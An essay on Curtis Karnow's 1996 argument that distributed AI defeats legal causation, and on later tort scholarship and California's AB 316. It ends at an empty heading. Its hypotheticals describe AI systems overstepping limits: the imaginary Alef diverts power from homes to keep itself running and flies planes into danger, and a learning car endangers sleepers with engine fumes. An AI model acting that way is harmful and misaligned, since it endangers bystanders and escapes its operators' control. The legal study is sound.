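# Curtis Karnow's 1996 argument about AI liability and its influence on later law and scholarship

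## Karnow's 1996 argument that legal causation fails

To win compensation under tort law, a person who has been harmed must show, among other things, that the defendant caused the harm. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Curtis Karnow (1996) argued that plaintiffs would no longer be able to show this once networks of interacting AI programs ran air traffic, power grids and much else. He expected such networks to do damage occasionally, and he thought no court would be able to identify the legally responsible cause. He proposed replacing lawsuits over fault with the Turing Registry, a body that would certify AI programs in return for a premium and pay for the harm they did.

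Karnow was then a partner in a San Francisco law firm that specialised in intellectual property and computer law, and had earlier been a federal prosecutor. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger made him a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court in 2005, according to the San Francisco Public Press in *Minority Challengers Wake Up Normally Sleepy Superior Court Races*. He had retired by October 2025, when the San Francisco City Attorney's Office announced his successor in *Lianne Dumas appointed to San Francisco Superior Court* (2025).

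Karnow summarized the paper at DEFCON III, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, in August 1995. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Complete Volume 11, Issue 1* lists the full article alongside one on online privacy and another on the liability of internet system operators. Karnow reprinted the article in 1997 in *Future Codes*, a book of his essays. Simpson (1997), in *Curtis E.A. Karnow's Future Codes*, found the book's technical explanations entertaining and easy to follow but thought no single essay covered its subject in depth.

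"Distributed" in the article's title refers to programs that are spread across many computers and work together to give the user one result. Karnow left aside whether such programs think or have intentions. His argument depends only on their making decisions nobody foresaw.

### Two questions about causation

A court asks two questions about causation, and Karnow's argument turns on only one of them.

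Causation in fact requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. The chain of circumstances between them can be of any length, and any number of other things can have contributed. Every tort claim requires this link, even in strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Karnow argues that the famous apparent exceptions require it too. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two people had fired guns and only one had hit the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one of them could prove his innocence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not tell which company had made the drug that injured her, and the same court let her recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. But in either case, a defendant who could prove that the bullet or the drug had come from someone else would not have been liable.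 On Karnow's reading, the court had shifted the burden of proof but kept the requirement of causation.

Any accident has many causes in fact. Karnow illustrates this with a factory that burns down after someone lights a match. Ordinarily we would say that the match, and the person who lit it, caused the fire. But suppose the factory exists to test matches, and for years its workers have lit billions of them in a fireproof room filled with inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in and the factory explodes. The ingredients are the same as in any other fire, yet we are inclined to blame the leak. We could also trace the cause to the gas supplier, the architect, or the officials who knew about the plant and did nothing. We could even decide that testing matches is so dangerous that whoever runs such a plant should pay for all the damage it does, even if they were careful.

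The chemistry does not determine which of these causes carries liability, so the court chooses one, which is called the proximate cause, or legal cause. Karnow acknowledges that this is a policy choice. Courts single out the people who could have avoided the harm and whom society wants to encourage to avoid it.

Courts apply a test of reasonable foreseeability, which asks whether a reasonable person would have expected the type of harm that occurred. The actual defendant's expectations do not matter. For example, suppose a contractor builds a weak foundation, an earthquake shakes the building, and a falling brick kills a pedestrian. The contractor is liable if the court thinks a builder should have expected an earthquake. Otherwise, the earthquake is a superseding cause, a later and unforeseeable event that frees the earlier actor from liability. Human acts can have the same effect. In *Lopez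 v. McDonald's* (1987), a California appeal court held that the restaurant chain was not liable for the deaths of customers in a mass shooting because the company could not have foreseen it.

The standard of foreseeability also changes over time. Bars were once not liable for harm caused by customers they watched drive away drunk, but by 1996 they sometimes were. Karnow observed that what counts as foreseeable depends partly on how much the public knows about technology. This is a problem for his argument, since people who have lived with AI failures for some years may come to foresee them.

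### Why the responsible cause disappears

Karnow first describes the "expert systems" of his day, which did one job, such as diagnosing engine faults, and worked only on data that somebody had prepared for them. If a doctor used the engine program on a patient, it would be clear whom to sue. He groups neural networks with these programs, which dates the article, because the ones he describes learned a single task, such as recognising a face or a diseased organ, and were no use outside it.

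Programs to which people could hand over their judgment would have to be different. Karnow modeled them on the programs of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which solved problems by finding analogies and worked out for themselves which features of a problem mattered. Over many runs, these programs occasionally produced bizarre answers. Hofstadter thought they could follow insightful paths only if they were also free to follow risky ones. Karnow inferred that intelligent programs are certain, over the long run, to make surprising and destructive decisions, which he called pathological, and that nobody can know in advance when or how. He did not regard these decisions as bugs, because a program incapable of them would lose the flexibility that made it useful. Karnow was extrapolating a long way, from Hofstadter's small-scale programs to commercial products a decade off.

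Karnow's argument was stronger where it relied on the ordinary difficulty of testing software. Borrowing a calculation from the writer Lauren Wiener, he imagined a program with twenty commands that a user may call in any order. There are 20 possible sequences of one command, 400 of two, and 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, of ten. Even for a fixed program on a known machine, testing every ten-command sequence at one second each would take about 300,000 years.

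Karnow wrote about programs he called agents, which start at one site and run at another, often without their owner knowing where. In one of his examples, an agent detects that its user has been phoning people in area code 213, finds a trip in the calendar for Friday, contacts the airline's computer and books a flight. To do so, it has to interact with agents that other people wrote, on computers that other people run. A harmful result may therefore come from the combined code of dozens of people, none of whom made the error.

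Having many contributors does not by itself defeat a tort claim. Karnow cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a Californian drowning case, for the proposition that everyone who contributed to a death may be liable, including those whose carelessness alone would never have caused it. His argument that causation fails therefore also depends on polymorphism. Karnow calls a program polymorphic if its code or data change as it runs, so that it has no fixed identity. He thought every program is polymorphic when examined closely, because what we call a program is a shifting collection of smaller files that it shares with other programs. When Windows users installed Microsoft's internet software in 1995, the installer quietly replaced a shared file that rival products depended on, and the rivals stopped working even though nobody had changed the rival programs themselves. Agents that rewrite one another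 change constantly, so the combination that caused the harm may no longer exist a moment later.

Karnow argues that legal causation fails for two reasons. Useful agents are unpredictable, so nobody can foresee the specific failure. They are also scattered and polymorphic, so nothing lasts long enough for a court to single it out as the responsible cause.

### Alef

Karnow applied his argument to an imaginary air traffic control system called Alef. Alef has no central program. Its agents run on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, and in satellites, control towers and airport vehicles. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of these agents, pilots wrote some for their own planes, staff in towers and weather stations wrote others, and other agents wrote some too. Agents continually join and leave the system. Alef may route an arriving jet differently from one day to the next, and it may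 fly the aircraft itself in an emergency.

Suppose that an aircraft suddenly loses height because it has nearly collided with another. Alef deals with new problems by likening them to old ones, and here it picks the wrong analogy, taking the loss of height as evidence of fuel trouble. Karnow lists other mistakes of the same kind. Alef might learn that proximity warnings sound long before a collision is imminent, and so send planes closer to obstacles than it should. It might divert electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. Two of its processes might compete for memory and cause it to drop contact with a pilot at the worst moment.

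Karnow agrees that designers can easily impose fixed rules on Alef, which he calls global constraints, once a problem has appeared. One such rule might set a minimum distance between aircraft. But he objects that the designers do not know the problems beforehand. Each rule also replaces a judgment that Alef would have made on the facts with one that people made earlier, without the facts. With enough rules, Alef becomes an expert system again. The designers cannot isolate Alef either, because it exists only as part of a network.

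This shows that constraints have drawbacks, but not who should pay when a designer leaves them out. Karnow accepts that people could prevent the injuries by doing without such agents, but he expects them to use the agents anyway, just as they drive cars despite some 29,000 road deaths a year. The match factory example had already suggested that whoever runs a very dangerous operation could be made to pay for all the harm it does, but Karnow does not return to that option when he discusses Alef.

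### Human defendants and program defendants

The first of Karnow's two conclusions is that the people behind Alef are not liable for its misjudgments. He argues that they would be liable only if they should have foreseen the type of harm that happened, not just some kind of damage, which everyone expects from software. Alef's particular misjudgments are not reasonably foreseeable, he says, so courts should treat them as superseding causes, like the unexpected fog or storm that excused defendants in the past.

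Karnow also gave a real example. In 1995 a hard-drive controller that had worked well with earlier software began to corrupt data when people ran it with new operating systems such as IBM's OS/2 Warp. One could blame the maker of either product. Karnow thought that no reasonable person would have predicted the conflict, so neither maker should pay. He later applied this reasoning to robots in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013).

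As Karnow states the test, a defendant must foresee the type of harm, and a mid-air collision is the type of harm anyone would expect from bad air traffic control. Nobody could foresee how Alef would cause one, but Karnow conflates the type of harm with the way it came about when he says that Alef's "specific pathological judgment calls" are unforeseeable. A court that asked only whether the type of harm was foreseeable could accept everything he says about Alef and still find a human liable.

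His second conclusion is that blaming the programs instead achieves nothing. A program cannot defend itself in court or pay damages. In a 1994 article, Karnow had sketched a scheme for giving electronic personalities legal standing, but he says it does not solve this problem. The more fundamental reason is that the programs are as scattered as the people. An agent may be central to what Alef is doing at one moment, part of the background at the next, and then absent. Karnow writes that the error is "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements." A court that wants to hold a carmaker responsible for an exploding car can find the carmaker, but here it would find many causes in fact and no policy reason to prefer any of them.

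This second conclusion depends on whether a court must look inside Alef or can treat the whole system as a single thing with somebody in charge of it, not on how generously the court reads foreseeability. Karnow thinks the boundaries of such a system are a convenient fiction, though he allows that the law works well enough with similar fictions, such as the corporation.

### The Turing Registry

Karnow wanted a remedy that would not require repeated lawsuits. He named it after Alan Turing, the mathematician who devised the formal model of the computer, an idea he took from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Karnow based the remedy on a comparison with insurance. An insurer cannot predict which of its customers will crash a car, but it can estimate how many will. Karnow thought one could likewise estimate the risk an agent poses without foreseeing any particular failure.

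The developer of a travel-booking agent, for example, submits it to the Registry. The Registry asks how likely the agent is to deal with agents outside the travel business, whether it contains a virus, how well it responds to remote instructions, and which decisions it can make alone. It uses the answers to set a premium. The more intelligent the agent, the higher the premium, because an agent that reacts freely in many settings can do harm in all of them. An agent that could reach the controls of a nuclear power plant would cost a great deal to certify. Once the developer has paid, the Registry places an encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines and hotels let in only agents with a certificate, so the developer has to buy certification for the agent to be useful.

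Polymorphism is a problem for this scheme, just as it is for a lawsuit. If Alef's code is always changing, it is unclear what the Registry has certified or how anyone would recognise it two years later. Karnow compares the task to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He takes his solution from biology, where a virus that mutates to evade the immune system still keeps some of its genetic sequence unchanged. A program could also keep one element fixed while the rest varied. The Registry would certify only programs that attach an encrypted tag to every message they send. Computers on the network would check the tag and refuse any message without it. They would not need to know which program had sent the message, or where that program began and ended.

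The Registry pays if a certified agent was involved as a cause in fact, without asking about fault or proximate cause. It applies the same test whether an agent scrambles an airline's database, an agent blocks out five floors of a hotel at Christmas as a precaution, or Alef flies a plane into a mountain.

Karnow's thesis is therefore narrower than some of his language. He writes that AI will "eviscerate the very idea of cause and effect," but he cannot mean this literally, because the Registry must establish cause in fact to determine when to pay. In his closing pages he grants that we may well know that AI programs were among the causes of an accident. He thinks we cannot choose among those causes, and the Registry makes that choice unnecessary.

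This is also why he denies that the Registry is insurance in the traditional sense. Liability insurance pays when someone proves a tort against the policyholder, which requires proving proximate cause. Policies that cover a person's own losses raise the same problem, because even the broadest exclude some risks, and the parties then argue over whether an excluded risk was the proximate cause of the loss.

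Karnow acknowledged that the Registry would leave some problems unsolved. Lawsuits would continue, though he expected most to be ordinary contract disputes, for instance when the Registry refused to pay a damaged site or to certify a programmer's agent. A site owner could still sue someone who had built an agent to do damage. People outside the network would fare worse, because if Alef took electricity from a neighbourhood, the residents would have no certified computer through which to claim. Karnow offered them mainly the hope that the network would one day extend to the power grid. He also left open which losses the Registry should cover if, for example, an error by Alef corrupted data, brought down an aircraft, and depressed the share price of a company that makes radar parts. He suggested that the Registry could limit itself by contract to immediate damage, or cap what it pays for each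 agent, site or event. It might also insist that sites keep backups and restrict what agents can do, but heavy restrictions would bring back the global constraints he had rejected.

The remaining difficulty is assessing risk. Karnow had argued that nobody can verify complex software, and ensembles of agents would be even harder to verify. He replied that the Registry does not need to establish that an agent is reliable, only how likely it is to behave dangerously over the long run. He left open whether inspecting an agent could reveal that likelihood, calling this a technical question beyond the scope of his article, although the premium depends on the answer.

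## Whether unforeseeable AI behaviour defeats tort claims

Karnow's 2013 paper on robots became a chapter of *Robot Law* (2016), edited by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr. The paper reaches a milder conclusion than his 1996 article. Karnow writes that negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) and strict liability are both "likely insufficient" to make people and companies pay for what their autonomous robots do.

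Karnow's definition of "autonomous" excludes the drones of the time, armed or unarmed, so flying without a pilot on board is not enough to make a machine autonomous. His claim is mostly about machines that did not yet exist. He also speculates that traditional tort law may eventually reach the actions of intelligent robots, and that courts will apply its tests differently as a result. In 1996 he had only noted that public knowledge of technology affects what counts as foreseeable.

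Karnow treats foreseeability as central to tort liability. Unforeseeable behaviour is a problem for negligence because people are careless only about dangers they ought to have expected. It can also be a problem for strict liability. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that strict liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes an activity exceptionally dangerous. A company that blasts rock must pay when debris hits a house, however careful it was, but it need not pay for every odd consequence of the noise. If a robot did a kind of harm that nobody associates with robots, its owner might not be liable under either negligence or strict liability.

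Huberman cites Karnow's chapter, together with work by Calo and Peter Asaro, for the claim that traditional tort doctrine "would not ground liability" for some harm caused by learning machines. Rachum-Twaig (2020) similarly argues that negligence and products liability are inadequate because nobody can predict or explain what robots do, though the similarity is not evidence of Karnow's influence.

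### Calo on emergent behaviour

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls the same property "emergence", meaning useful and unpredictable behaviour. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that robots decide things, and he sees nothing like intent in the robots of his day. In his simplest example, someone buys a robot and sends it to deliver a package, which it does in an unexpected way that badly injures a bystander. Nobody intended the injury or had reason to expect it.

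Calo thinks this will happen most often when several systems interact. He mentions the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and a book that pricing software listed on Amazon for $23.6 million. He writes that courts may need a test other than foreseeability if such systems prove very useful but still surprise everyone involved. He expects the law to rely more on managing risk, as financial and environmental regulators already do.

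This is close to Karnow's argument, but Calo cites the 1996 article for a different point, that it is practically impossible to test software thoroughly. He is also less pessimistic about ordinary accidents. In Communications of the ACM he wrote that he was "reasonably convinced" that American common law would adapt to driverless cars, but he was baffled by how courts should deal with categories of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

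Calo also separates lost data from physical injury, a distinction Karnow's examples blur. Courts have often refused compensation for lost data under the economic loss doctrine, which limits tort claims for purely financial harm, but they have let claims proceed when faulty software physically injured someone. The owner of a hard drive corrupted by an incompatible controller, as in Karnow's 1995 example, might therefore have lost in court even if the conflict had been entirely foreseeable. The doctrine would not block a claim by the family of a passenger killed by Alef, Karnow's imaginary air traffic system.

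Samir Chopra and Laurence White devote a chapter of *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) to tort, and Cofone (2018) cites the book in the same footnote as Karnow's paper. Chopra and White propose that the law treat software as though it had intentions. Calo objects that this sometimes helps the law achieve its aims and sometimes hinders it, and that they have no theory of how to tell which. Treating a program like an employee would not avoid the problem of foreseeability either. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even when not at fault, but only for those within the scope of the job, and courts use foreseeability to decide that scope.

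### How broadly to describe the harm

Suppose Alef mistakes a loss of height for fuel trouble and so directs one aircraft into another. The passengers' lawyer says that bad air traffic control caused aircraft to collide, which anyone would have foreseen. The defendant's lawyer says that an agent on one aircraft reported a loss of height, an agent in a control tower likened the report to an old fuel leak, and an agent written by some pilot cleared a descent because of that comparison. Nobody would have foreseen that sequence of events. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court cannot use the facts of the accident to choose between them.

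Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI agents to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular chain of events. The same dispute arose in two older British decisions about burns, which Huberman compares. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a worker had left a manhole open and unattended, with warning lamps beside it. Children knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid. The employer should have guarded against a splash, but the cover disintegrated and the liquid erupted instead. The Court of Appeal described the risk as burns from splashing, and the injured worker lost.

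Suppose that Alef's designers carelessly let it work from late radar data. The obvious danger is that Alef will get an aircraft's position wrong. Instead, the late data lead it to make the mistaken comparison with the fuel leak, which causes the aircraft to collide. A court that followed *Hughes* would hold the designers liable, but one that followed *Doughty* might not.

Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, says that American courts have tended towards the broader description. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a man into a vat of boiling liquid, and the man caught fire. New York's highest court held that the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated" and left it to a jury to decide whether the accident was foreseeable. Karnow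 could have addressed this decision in 1996.

Kowert was answering the argument that AI behaviour is a superseding cause, but in Matthew Scherer's 2016 version rather than Karnow's. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that a zoo cannot let a tiger escape and then blame the tiger for the mauling. An intervening event does not excuse people who had a duty to guard against events of that kind. If Alef's designers had a duty to contain a system they knew would sometimes behave bizarrely, its bizarre behaviour cannot excuse them.

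Whether they had such a duty is a separate question, and courts in most American states consider foreseeability there too. Abungu distinguishes three stages at which foreseeability matters. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach was the proximate cause of the injury. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Elsewhere, many judges ask whether the plaintiff's particular injury was foreseeable, which favours the defendant's description and can end a case before a jury hears it. Karnow, whose argument is about proximate cause, overlooks this earlier opportunity for defendants to defeat a claim.

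Abungu proposes that judges at the duty stage define foreseeable harm in broad categories, accepting that AI agents may injure people because they malfunction, because someone misuses them, or because they act against their developers' intentions. Abungu reasons that developers choose to make systems opaque and independent to improve performance, and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Karnow came close to this premise when he said that flexible programs are useful for the same reason that they are dangerous, but he drew the opposite conclusion about liability.

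One weakness in Abungu's justification is that developers may have had no equally capable transparent system to choose, since Abungu concedes that researchers still have great difficulty interpreting large neural networks. Developers did still choose to release the opaque one. The proposal also keeps the detailed inquiry into proximate cause, so that liability does not extend too far. A plaintiff could therefore get past the judge on the broad description and then lose before the jury on the narrow one.

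### What remains of Karnow's argument

Karnow could point out that American courts sometimes consider the chain of events that led to an injury. Abungu lists an unexpected chain among the reasons a claim may fail at proximate cause. But the case Abungu cites, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, is a poor precedent for someone defending Alef. A collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger, and the court found the injury foreseeable.

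He has a better reply, which is that even if the harm is described broadly as "aircraft collide", the passengers must still show that somebody was careless. Every system of air traffic control, including one with human controllers, carries some risk of collision, and running one is not careless for that reason alone. Huberman makes a similar point about a Canadian case, *Assiniboine v Hoffer* (1971). A father started a motor toboggan by a dangerous method of his own, his son lost control of it, and it broke a gas pipe at a school, which then caught fire and exploded. The court held the father liable for an explosion nobody would have predicted, but it could start from his dangerous act. If Alef's designers took every reasonable precaution, a court has no such act to start from.

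Huberman sees a further difficulty for plaintiffs, who may find a careless act but be unable to show that it caused the harm, because the machine may have learned the dangerous behaviour later from its surroundings. This problem is closer to Karnow's worry about polymorphic programs than to his worry about foreseeability, and describing the harm more broadly does not remove it.

The strength of the reply depends on what counts as a reasonable precaution. Kowert uses Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that, without a rule on minimum distance, Alef has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a collision that would cost $1 billion. PL is then $100,000 a year, and the designers are careless if they omit a rule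 that costs less than that. Karnow's objection to such rules is in effect that B is higher than it looks, because each rule makes the system less intelligent, and that nobody knows P until the accident has happened.

Kowert doubts that juries would be sympathetic. General Motors argued that its pickup trucks were safer overall than most vehicles and that any fuel tank carries some risk of fire, and a jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. But those plaintiffs could point to a specific flaw, a tank outside the frame, and Alef's victims would have to find one too. They might succeed, because a missing rule is easy to identify after an accident, and a lawyer can tell the jury that adding it would have taken only a few more lines of code. Judges are supposed to guard against such hindsight, but Kowert expects it to influence juries anyway.

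Karnow's argument works best for unfamiliar types of harm, so the near-collision was a poor example. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, Calo describes a hybrid car that teaches itself to start each day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, and it runs its petrol engine to recharge. In a closed garage, the fumes could kill people asleep in the house. Karnow's example of Alef diverting electricity from nearby homes is comparable, since a reasonable person might not expect air traffic control to switch off a neighbour's ventilator. Even in these cases, a plaintiff could describe the harm more broadly, such as "engine fumes kill people indoors", and the broader the description, the less foreseeability limits anyone's liability.

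### Liability without proof of carelessness

One solution is strict liability, which applies even when nobody was careless. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) regards existing machines as instruments of the people who design them and help determine how they make decisions. Those people may be held responsible for the harm the machines cause. He writes that fully autonomous machines may be different, and he favours strict liability for them. Abungu cites him for two reasons commonly given for strict liability, that victims should be sure of compensation and that those who profit from AI should bear the cost of the injuries.

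Strict liability would help with Alef's collision. A court applying it describes the risk broadly from the start, as the danger of the activity itself, and collisions are what make air traffic control dangerous. Karnow raised this option with his match factory and then dropped it. But as Huberman describes the doctrine, the activity must be riskier than people's ordinary dealings with one another. It would be awkward to say that of Alef if it caused fewer crashes than human controllers did. A legislature could impose strict liability anyway, but it would still have to decide who pays when manufacturers, pilots and control towers all run parts of the system. The Turing Registry avoids that question by paying the victims itself.

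Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2020) rejects what he calls a "tentative consensus" that robots will pose formidable problems for negligence law. The title refers to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. In the classic case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show what the warehouse's owner had done wrong, because barrels do not usually fall from warehouses unless someone has been careless. The owner was also better placed to explain the accident, much as an AI developer is.

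A plaintiff would face two obstacles in using the doctrine against Alef. First, the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Calo doubts that anyone could show this where, say, several robots had helped to diagnose and treat a hospital patient. Courts have relaxed this requirement before. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court let a patient who had been unconscious during surgery use the doctrine against several doctors and nurses, although he did not know which of them had injured him. Second, if, as Karnow assumes, even carefully designed agents are bound to make destructive decisions now and then, an accident is weak evidence that anyone was careless. Casey's approach is therefore better suited to crashes that good engineering normally prevents than to the rare failures that interested Karnow.

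Juries can also divide responsibility, which makes it less important to find a single legal cause. Kowert explains that superseding cause developed when courts could not apportion damages, so a judge who thought a minor contributor should not pay for everything had to excuse that contributor altogether. Most states now use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each negligent party a percentage. In states that also keep joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of those parties. Even so, the US Supreme Court noted in 1996, the year of Karnow's article, that at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still recognised superseding cause. Apportionment helps when many people contributed to an accident, but only if at least one of them was negligent.

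### California's AB 316

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell that added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The statute's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Karnow's Alef would meet that definition, and the statute would apply to everyone who had written or used one of its agents.

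The legislature acted as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The committee quoted a 2023 article by Michael Duffy on "machine defendants", but not Karnow.

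The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill in September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Under the enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of another person's or entity's comparative fault.

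Karnow thought courts should treat AI misjudgments as superseding causes. Calling Alef's mistake a superseding cause means saying that Alef acted independently, which sounds like the defence the statute forbids, and that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, which the statute still lets defendants argue. A court could therefore treat the combined argument as either forbidden or allowed. It may seldom need to decide, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, including proximate cause in a negligence case. A defendant using Karnow's argument in California would do best to leave out Alef's independence and argue only that no reasonable person would have expected the harm.

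## Responsibility gaps, legal personhood and the Turing Registry

Karnow's argument is about whether a court can pick one legally responsible cause out of many. Later writers often discuss it alongside the claims that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, and that the machine itself should be a legal person, meaning that it could hold rights and duties under the law. Karnow had some sympathy with the claim about blame, since he worried that courts would make people pay for damage they could not have prevented. He did not think making programs legal persons would help.

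### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021). A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and no person had enough control or foresight to be fairly held responsible. Matthias's 2004 article does not cite Karnow, so the similarities between their work are not evidence of influence.

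In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control, even if those instructions are only common knowledge. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't have to allow for explosions.

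A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can argue that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on records it made on Mars, which were not part of the original program.

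Matthias also argues that such mistakes are unavoidable. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly, so its designer has to permit errors. Karnow had said much the same about Hofstadter's programs. But the two disagree about the use of statistics. In a footnote, Matthias supposes that 97% of self-adjusting elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and says this figure would not help decide who is responsible for a particular failure. The Turing Registry needs only such figures, because it does not involve deciding who is to blame.

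The Registry could therefore compensate victims without closing the responsibility gap Matthias describes. He accepts that compensation and responsibility are separate. When a remotely driven rover is lost in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, he says, society bears the cost collectively, for example through taxation or insurance. He objects that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

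That objection is weakest when applied to the decision to use the machine at all. An elevator's maker may be unable to predict that it will strand someone on the 34th floor, but the maker chose to sell an elevator that learns by making mistakes. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks people will not give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. These are reasons to think the maker was justified in selling the elevator, but someone can be justified in taking a risk and still owe something to the people it harms.

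### Causation, blame and personhood come apart

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Asaro, in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, likewise describes the legal terms as interconnected with moral responsibility. The distinction matters for Karnow's argument because a court can struggle to establish causation even when it is obvious whom to blame, and can establish it easily when nobody is to blame.

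One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that experiments with its gait. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. Causation is simple here because the robot has one maker, and anyone would expect that a heavy toy running around indoors might hit a child. A legislature could hold the maker liable regardless of fault, and courts could easily apply the rule. If Matthias is right, it would still be unfair to blame the maker or the parents.

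Suppose that the head of an airport puts Alef in charge of landings to save money, even though the controllers have warned that it is not ready. Alef flies a plane into a mountain after an exchange between agents that nobody could have predicted. A court that accepted Karnow's argument would treat Alef's misjudgment as a superseding cause and find no human liable. But there is no responsibility gap, because the head of the airport knew of the danger, could have refused to take the risk, and is to blame for taking it.

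Legal personhood does not depend on a responsibility gap or a failure of causation. Chopra and White point out in *Artificial Agents* that English admiralty law lets people sue a ship as a legal person even when a drunken captain obviously caused the collision and is obviously to blame. The Turing Registry responds to the failure of causation without making any program a legal person.

Some writers do cite a responsibility gap as a reason for legal personhood. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposes giving autonomous software agents partial legal capacity to stop the gap from growing. Auer (2019) replies that this status is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner identifies. She is right at least that it is unnecessary for compensation, since victims can recover from a fund or under strict liability whether or not anyone is to blame. Teubner would need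 another reason to make the software itself liable.

### Karnow's electronic personalities

Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, review almost two decades of writing on whether software agents should become legal persons. They report that Karnow, in his 1996 article, thought it arbitrary to hold any part of the network liable, or the network as a whole, and that he proposed the Registry instead. This summary is more accurate than the heading above it, "Accountability: Towards Full Personhood?", which also covers Teubner and Matthias and could suggest that Karnow wanted full personhood for AI.

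By 2007, Matthias was arguing in a German dissertation that the law should hold some future machines themselves accountable. According to Koops and colleagues, he sets five conditions, which include having intentions and being able to distinguish intended results from those merely foreseen. He interprets these conditions functionally, so a machine could meet them without resembling a human being. It could earn money, manage a bank account and buy insurance, and so pay for the damage it did. Koops and colleagues find this fairly convincing for contracts and, to some extent, for torts. They are less convinced by his suggestion that punishing a machine could serve as retribution if it satisfied the victim.

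Karnow had already considered legal personhood and set it aside. In note 174 of the 1996 article, he says his 1994 framework for electronic personalities does not "address or solve" the problems of distributed agency and the breakdown of causation.

In *The Encrypted Self*, Karnow (1994) proposed a legal fiction to protect people's privacy as more of their business moved online. He called it an "eper", short for electronic person, meaning a program that deals with others on a human's behalf. Someone might use one eper to borrow library books and another to deal with a hospital. Encryption would hide the link between each eper and its owner, so the librarian could not find out about the hospital visit.

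To do this work, an eper would need money, a bank account and access to credit. It would also need the right to withhold all information except what identified the eper itself, and to do business without discrimination, so that an airline could not refuse to sell a ticket to an eper that had the money. Karnow added a right to free speech but thought epers needed it least, because people usually want others to know who is speaking. He also warned against mistaking epers for humans, or promoting them in "some mistaken, bizarre push for the next generation of intelligent beings."

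Karnow modeled the eper on the company. Courts normally hold a company liable rather than its shareholders, but they disregard the company if its owners use it for fraud. He thought courts could likewise look behind an eper to the human who had misused it. This works if each eper has one human behind it, but Alef has many, and a court would still be unable to choose between them.

Koops and colleagues suggest that, in the medium term, the law might give software agents a limited form of personhood, with strict liability and a public register. But they warn, citing Karnow, that agents that move and change may be hard to identify. If nobody can tell which agent did the damage, making the agent liable achieves nothing. The victim could be worse off if the law had also released the owner from liability.

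### Two kinds of register

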